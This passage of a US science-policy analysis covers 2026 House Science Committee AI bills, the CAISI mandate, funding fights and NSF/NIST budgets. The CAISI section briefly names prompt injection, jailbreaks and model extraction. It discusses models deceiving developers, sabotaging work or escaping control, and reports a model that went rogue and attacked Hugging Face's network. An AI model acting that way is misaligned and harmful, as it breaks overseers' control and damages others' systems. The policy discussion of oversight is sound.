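| Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act (H.R. 8893) | Support standards for detecting and labeling AI-generated content | 35–0 |
| AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333) | Create a voluntary program and database for reporting AI flaws | 29–0 |
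| Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334) | Train people to build and evaluate trustworthy AI | 35–0 |
| Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act (H.R. 9372) | Improve measurement of data centers' energy and water use | 34–1 |

Lofgren called the bills "smart and essential" in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (Lofgren, 2026). The bill on deceptive content addresses part of her January complaint about deepfakes, although it relies on voluntary standards. The members agreed partly because they put off the harder questions by withdrawing seven amendments, including proposals on child safety and age verification. The committee voted down two others, both Democratic proposals to add programs to the NSF education bill.

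### What the CAISI bill covers

Obernolte introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act with Babin and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, among the cosponsors. It would change the center's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. (The drafters left the old name in the bill's table of contents.)

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, would have the center do most of what it does now. The center would sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It would assess models from the United States and foreign adversaries, and help NIST's laboratories write voluntary standards. It would first have to define which AI systems are important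 enough to cover.

Under the bill, the center would have no regulatory or enforcement power. It could not publish information from a company without consent, and no federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the company's related activities. Publishing the center's evaluations would be optional. These protections should make companies more willing to take part, but the center could learn of a serious danger and have no power to make the company fix it.

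Most of the threats the bill lists are things people do to or with a model, such as jailbreaks, tampering, prompt injection (hiding malicious instructions in material a model reads) and model extraction (copying a model's abilities by querying it). The bill does not mention models that deceive their developers or escape their control, although the Action Plan had at least called for research on controlling AI systems.

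The House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), offered by Foushee, would have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the list of threats. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and sabotage would include a model secretly undermining its assigned work. Foushee withdrew the amendment, but it also contained assessments of risks to children, so the withdrawal is not good evidence that Republicans objected to the misalignment language.

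The House Science Committee adopted an amendment from George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that adds autonomous AI research to the risks the center may evaluate, where "practicable and appropriate". It also adopted one from Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, on testing systems that take "self-directed actions" toward a user's goal. Both amendments come close to addressing the problem of control. The bill's broad language on national security risks would probably allow the center's director to test for deception, but nothing in the bill would require it.

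The omission looked more serious a month later, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the network of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Obernolte told Kratsios at another hearing that the incident underscored "the urgency of CAISI's mission". Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on the committee, sought to add rules for containing models to the FRONTIER Act, the separate bill on audits and transparency that House members had introduced that month.

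Obernolte's draft with Trahan would give the center a much larger role. LawAI, a legal research institute, called that role "quasi-regulatory" because the center would leave NIST and administer the draft's rules on audits and transparency. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* instead promotes H.R. 9363 as keeping NIST out of regulation. Obernolte supports both, so he may see the narrower H.R. 9363 as a first step.

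### How much money CAISI needs

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the center for fiscal 2026. Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 through 2032, but he called that figure "insufficient" at the markup. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because, he said, nobody could yet know the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

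Babin went further in his opening statement, published by the House Science Committee, fully supporting the amendments to raise the authorization and saying funding "should perhaps be higher than the proposed amendments". If he had Obernolte's $100 million in mind, he was suggesting more than ten times what the center received in 2026. But he also warned against a figure that might "undermine future progress on the bill", and the committee left the $20 million in place.

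The limit on hiring could matter as much as the total. The bill would let the commerce secretary bypass civil service rules for up to 15 technical experts and pay them as much as the vice president. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too. Kratsios said in July that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the people it needs can easily earn more in private companies, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Lofgren said she would have voted for the $100 million. The leading members of both parties and the White House therefore wanted a better-funded center. But the $100 million would have been only an authorization, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

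### Federal data and computing power

Babin introduced his own bill, the AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, on June 18, 2026, with Lofgren as cosponsor. Under the bill, NIST would write voluntary guidelines on how agencies should format, label, document, check and maintain data so that developers can train AI models on it. The institute could also run up to two pilot programs at a time, with priority for fields such as biotechnology.

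The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026) authorizes no money and forbids NIST to move funds from its other programs to carry it out. An agency that finds the guidelines too expensive could ignore them. A similar Senate bill from March would have OSTP make agencies follow NIST's standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government to Ready Data for AI Firms in Bipartisan Senate Bill* (2026).

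Babin made the case for his bill in a July 15 Washington Examiner article, *Trump sees the China threat* (2026). He wrote that much federal data is hard to find or inconsistently formatted, and that researchers often spend more time organizing data than using it. "Government cannot manufacture the next breakthrough", he wrote, but it can give researchers and entrepreneurs the tools they need. This is his clearest account of what the government should do for AI besides removing obstacles.

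The CREATE AI Act applies the same idea to computing power. NAIRR, a pilot since 2024, would be open to teachers, students and small businesses as well as researchers. Obernolte argued at the markup that without NAIRR, as training costs rise, advanced research might take place only "behind closed doors" at large companies. NAIRR can't match the companies' spending, but academics can do much useful work on existing models without training the largest ones.

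### The data center dispute

The only open dispute at the markup was over the data center bill. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to amend it to have NIST study how data centers' energy and water use affects nearby communities. She said the majority had "threatened to pull the bill if I even offered this amendment", and that she did not know whether the threat came from Babin or his staff. Babin answered that he encourages "robust debate" but that members should not assume the committee will consider or adopt an amendment just because someone offers it. In Roll Call's account, he neither confirmed nor denied the threat.

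Democrats listed Rivas's amendment as "withdrawn" in the House Science Committee's *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, while the Republicans' page on the markup omits it. Both could be accurate, because Rivas never formally offered it. If her account is right, the majority used the chairman's control of the agenda to settle the matter before any vote. Subramanyam, a fellow Democrat, sponsored the bill, so offering the amendment would have lost her own party a bill.

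### Where the bills stand

None of the ten bills appears to have become law by early December 2026, and there is no sign that the full House has voted on any of them. PolicyRisk's tracking page for the CAISI bill, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, still listed it as in committee in late August. The sponsors' best remaining chance is to attach the bills to must-pass legislation before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

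Lofgren would be well placed to revive them as chair, since she supported all ten and sponsored or cosponsored two. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, has already called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). Until Congress gives CAISI a permanent basis in law, a commerce secretary can change its mission by announcement, as Lutnick did in 2025.

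## The budgets of NSF and NIST

CAISI takes up less than 1% of NIST's budget. The parties agreed that it needed more money, but they disagreed over funding for the rest of NIST and for NSF. The Trump administration asked Congress two years in a row to cut both agencies' budgets deeply.

### Two views of federal research

In his opening statement of February 2025, Babin said that businesses supported over $600 billion of the nearly $800 billion the country spent on research and development in 2021. Most business spending goes into developing products. But according to the House Science Committee's text of the statement, businesses also funded 36% of basic research, which seeks understanding without a product in view, compared with the federal government's 40%. Babin still wanted the government to fund basic research, train scientists, and back risky projects with "no obvious business cases".

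In a National Review article that July, which the Speaker of the House (2025) republished, Babin said the recent uncertainty in science came from "a lack of focus and direction," not a lack of funding. He accused the Biden administration of diverting research money to advocacy groups and favored projects. He also praised the research tax credit as part of the budget law that Trump had just signed. The credit lets companies subtract part of their research spending from their tax bills. It had been permanent since 2015, although Babin wrote of making it permanent. The law's larger change let companies deduct the full cost of domestic research in the year they pay for it.

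Babin's third theme was "Gold Standard Science", the title of a May 2025 executive order. The order requires research that federal agencies fund or conduct to meet nine standards, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty, and unbiased peer review. Few scientists would object to these aims, which concern the quality of research and can't determine how much of it the government should fund.

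Lofgren objects, as she did at the DeepSeek hearing, that the cuts weaken the United States against China. In July 2026, Babin held a hearing called "Unleashing the Golden Age of Science". In *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (Lofgren, 2026), she proposed adding "in the People's Republic of China" to the hearing's title.

### What the administration asked for and what Congress provided

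Most of the NSF figures below come from the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026) and the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a background paper for the July hearing. The Senate figure for 2027 is from the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Years are fiscal years, which begin the previous October, and no figures are adjusted for inflation.

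| NSF | Millions of dollars | Change from 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 enacted | 9,060 | |
| 2026 request | 3,903 | −57% |
| 2026 House committee bill | 7,000 | −23% |
| 2026 Senate committee bill | 9,000 | −1% |
| 2026 enacted | 8,750 | −3% |
| 2027 request | 3,963 | −56% |
| 2027 House committee bill | 7,000 | −23% |
| 2027 Senate draft (November 2026) | about 8,830 | −3% |

The 2025 figure includes $234 million for construction that Trump canceled, so the 2026 cut was about 1% of what NSF had been able to use. The 2026 law passed the House 397–28 and the Senate 82–15, and the administration eventually supported it, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

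Congress has not settled the agencies' 2027 budgets. House Republicans moved their bill through subcommittee on a party-line 8–6 vote (McKenzie, 2026, *House Republicans Propose Cutting Science Budgets, but by Less than Trump*). The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee published its own draft only in November (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A stopgap law funds the agencies until December 11.

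For NIST, the 2026 request comes from the University of Oregon's *White House releases FY2026 "skinny budget" with significant cuts to science*, and the House figure for that year comes from ASME's *House Appropriators Markup FY26 Spending Packages*.

| NIST | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| 2025 enacted | 1,157 |
| 2026 request | about 832 |
| 2026 House bill | about 1,200 |
| 2026 enacted, with earmarks | 1,847 |
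| 2026 enacted, without earmarks | 1,184 |
| 2027 request | 854 |
| 2027 House committee bill | about 1,000 |

Congress increased NIST's 2026 budget by 2%, not counting earmarks, which are one-time projects that members of Congress choose. All of that increase went to the agency's buildings, while the account that pays for laboratories and standards work fell from $857 million to $844 million. With the $663 million in earmarks included, the budget rose by 60%. The 2027 request would cut the budget by about 28% if earmarks are left out of both years, and by 54% if they are included.

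### What the requests would have done

Both requests for NSF included $655 million for AI, 3% more than NSF had planned to spend on it in 2024. The identical AI amounts support Kratsios's reply to Stevens in January 2026, when he called AI "the one area" with consistent proposed funding, according to Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead on how workforce churn will impact* (2026).

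Scientific American nevertheless reported that the 2027 request would cut NSF's AI research by 32%. Both statements can be true, because NSF seems to have raised its AI spending while the administration kept its proposal steady. A 32% cut to $655 million implies a starting point of about $960 million.

The 2026 request would have cut NSF's non-AI spending much more, by about 61% from its 2024 level. The computing directorate, which funds most academic computer science, would have lost 65% of its budget, and mathematics and physical sciences 67%. For 2027, NSF estimated that it would fund 7% of the proposals it received, down from 18%.

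Stevens warned that the 2026 request would eliminate about 500 jobs at NIST and weaken the agency's cybersecurity and privacy standards. The 2027 request would raise NIST's AI funding from $56 million to $73 million and add 34 AI positions, mostly for CAISI. It would cut quantum funding by $28 million and biotechnology funding by $19 million, and end the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that helps small manufacturers adopt new technology. The administration said the cuts would end "wasteful spending" and accused NIST of a "radical climate agenda", McKenzie reported in May.

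### Layoffs and canceled grants in 2025

The administration began cutting staff and grants before Congress had acted on any budget request. In February 2025, NSF dismissed 168 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and brought back roughly half of them in March. NIST dismissed 73 recently hired or promoted employees. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee counted 1,530 grants that NSF had terminated between Trump's inauguration and that spring.

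Congress later rejected the proposed cuts to research, but for 2026 it gave NSF the $355 million the administration wanted for staff and operations, down from $448 million. NSF therefore had a fifth less to spend on the people and systems that award its grants, while the amount of research money to award stayed nearly the same.

### What Babin did about it

Babin held his first hearing as chairman on February 5, 2025, days after the administration froze much federal funding. He did not mention the freeze, according to COSSA's *House SST Committee Holds Hearing on The State of U.S. Science*. Lofgren raised it, and one witness, Sudip Parikh of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, spoke of "self-inflicted wounds". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gave the hearing's best support for Babin's later argument about focus. He said that politicized research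 and bureaucracy had slowed breakthroughs at leading institutions, according to FABBS's *House Science Committee Hearing*.

In June 2025, Babin asked GAO to review how agencies and universities protect research from foreign theft. He does not appear to have written publicly against that year's cuts to NSF or NIST, or to have held a hearing on either agency's request. The committee was also slow to question the Energy Department, the other big funder of AI research in its jurisdiction. Lofgren complained in *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at DOE FY2027 Budget Request Hearing* (Lofgren, 2026) that the energy secretary first testified to the committee in June 2026, more than 16 months after taking office.

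In a July 2025 article, Babin said that the government should maintain "stable funding profiles" and advance basic research. That position is in tension with the administration's budget request. Seven weeks earlier, the administration had published the details of its plan to cut the NSF, the main funder of basic computer science, by more than half in one year. The article endorses Kratsios's agenda and does not mention the planned cut.

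Babin was willing to oppose the administration over NASA. At an April 2026 hearing on a proposed 23% cut, he described himself as a budget hawk but said that "shortchanging NASA is simply not smart", according to *House Science Committee Opposes Cuts in NASA's FY2027 Budget Request* (2026). He asked whether the country risked ceding leadership in space to China. Lofgren makes the same argument about NSF, which faced a cut more than twice as deep. Babin could reply that a race to the Moon, unlike research grants, has a date and a clear winner. But NASA is the agency he knows best and a major employer in his district, so his different treatment of NSF may be weak evidence of his view of basic research.

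### The July 2026 hearing

Kratsios was the only witness when the full committee took up the 2027 request on July 22, 2026. "A Golden Age is not measured by how much government spends", Babin told him, in a statement the committee published. He said what mattered was whether the money went to the right priorities and produced results. He praised the budget for favoring AI, quantum technology, advanced manufacturing, nuclear energy and biotechnology. His committee's background paper shows that NSF's spending would fall below 2025 levels in four of those areas: AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing.

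Babin also said that China had made AI a national priority "and is spending accordingly". He treated China's spending as a measure of the threat while arguing that America's total mattered less than how well the government used it. These positions are consistent only if the government was wasting money on a large scale. *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* reports that Kratsios argued this, saying that discovery had slowed even as federal funding rose (Kuo, 2026). If he is right, the government should change how it chooses projects, but that doesn't mean it should fund fewer than half as many.

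Kratsios announced $5 billion for using AI in science. Kovac (2026) reported in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies. It therefore does not add to the total.

The administration had also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than peer reviewers, choose which proposals to fund. Kratsios defended it by saying that fewer grants now pursue groundbreaking ideas. The rule seems to conflict with the "unbiased peer review" that the Gold Standard Science order requires. Congress later paused the rule in the stopgap law, according to Kovac's *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*.

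### Can companies replace NSF?

Companies could afford to replace the $5.2 billion that the administration's 2026 request would have cut from NSF, which is less than 1% of what businesses spent on research and development in 2021. But a company has little reason to pay for research that its competitors can use just as easily, or that may take thirty years to become profitable. Reinforcement learning, Lofgren's example at the DeepSeek hearing, was that kind of research.

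Babin's 36% figure shows that companies fund basic research, but not that they would fund more if the government withdrew. In May 2025, the National Science Board, which governs NSF, said that private money would not make up for "drastic reductions" in federal support, according to AIP's *The Week of May 19, 2025* (2025). The board had an interest in NSF's budget, but its members also knew the agency's work well. Trump dismissed all of them in April 2026.

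At the July hearing, Babin cited nearly $286 billion of private investment in American AI companies in a year. Much of that money goes to products, salaries and computing power. The research tax credit doesn't fill the gap either. It makes research cheaper for companies that were already inclined to do it, but universities get almost nothing from it because they pay little or no income tax.

Training for scientists may be the hardest thing to replace. Lofgren cited Association of American Universities figures showing that major research universities admitted 15% fewer PhD students for fall 2026 than a year before, and 13% fewer Americans. NSF is only one cause, since universities also faced cuts and delays at other agencies. AI companies hire heavily from PhD programs, and Babin himself lists training scientists among the government's jobs.

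### Does protecting AI protect the field?

The administration's plan would have raised AI's share of NSF's budget from 7% in 2024 to 17%. Babin sees this as focus, and there is a case for it if AI is the most important technology of the period.

The AI figure is a total for projects across the whole agency, but AI researchers also depend on money outside it. They use mathematics, statistics and computer systems that NSF funds under other headings, and many trained on grants that no one would have labeled AI. A 65% cut to the computing directorate would therefore have hurt AI research even if the AI figure had stayed the same. The $5 billion initiative aims to use AI in other sciences. A biologist who uses the money to design proteins with AI may do excellent work without making AI more reliable or better understood.

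The administration's focus on AI would probably have worked better at NIST than at NSF. AI standards draw on NIST's general expertise in measurement, but testing models is a fairly separate job, and CAISI could do more of it with more staff even while the rest of the agency shrank.

### Did Congress prevent the damage?

Congress has not enacted most of the cuts that alarmed Democrats. It rejected the administration's 2026 request and cut NSF's budget by 3% instead of the requested 57%, and the Senate has proposed nearly the same budget for 2027. Even the House bills, at $7 billion, would give the agency far more than the administration wanted.

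*NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) reported that NSF had made 6,200 awards by mid-September 2026, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. The agency had committed $6.3 billion, down from $8.1 billion. *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (Political Wire, 2026) cited an October New York Times report that NSF had withheld $1.4 billion that Congress intended for research, about a fifth of the agency's main research budget.

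Lofgren had raised this in July. She cited reports that the administration was "taxing" NSF's research directorates by up to 30% to pay for its own priorities, and called it "entirely illegal". Kratsios said he was not aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative" about what it funds. NSF doesn't have to return unspent money this year, so some of the missing grants may only be late, though a delay could still force labs to let students go.

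NSF has moved some of its money between directorates. Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, compared its 2024 and 2026 spending plans in *IMHO* (Widder, 2026). Congress gave the research account $7,176.5 million in both years, but NSF cut its six traditional research directorates by $860 million, or 16%, and raised funding for its newer technology directorate, which works with companies, by 46%. Congress had said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six, including computing, fell further than that.

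In its 2027 draft, the Senate complains that the administration ignored those limits and adds requirements on how quickly NSF must announce funding opportunities. The 5% limit was in the agreement that accompanied the 2026 law, and NSF went below it within months.
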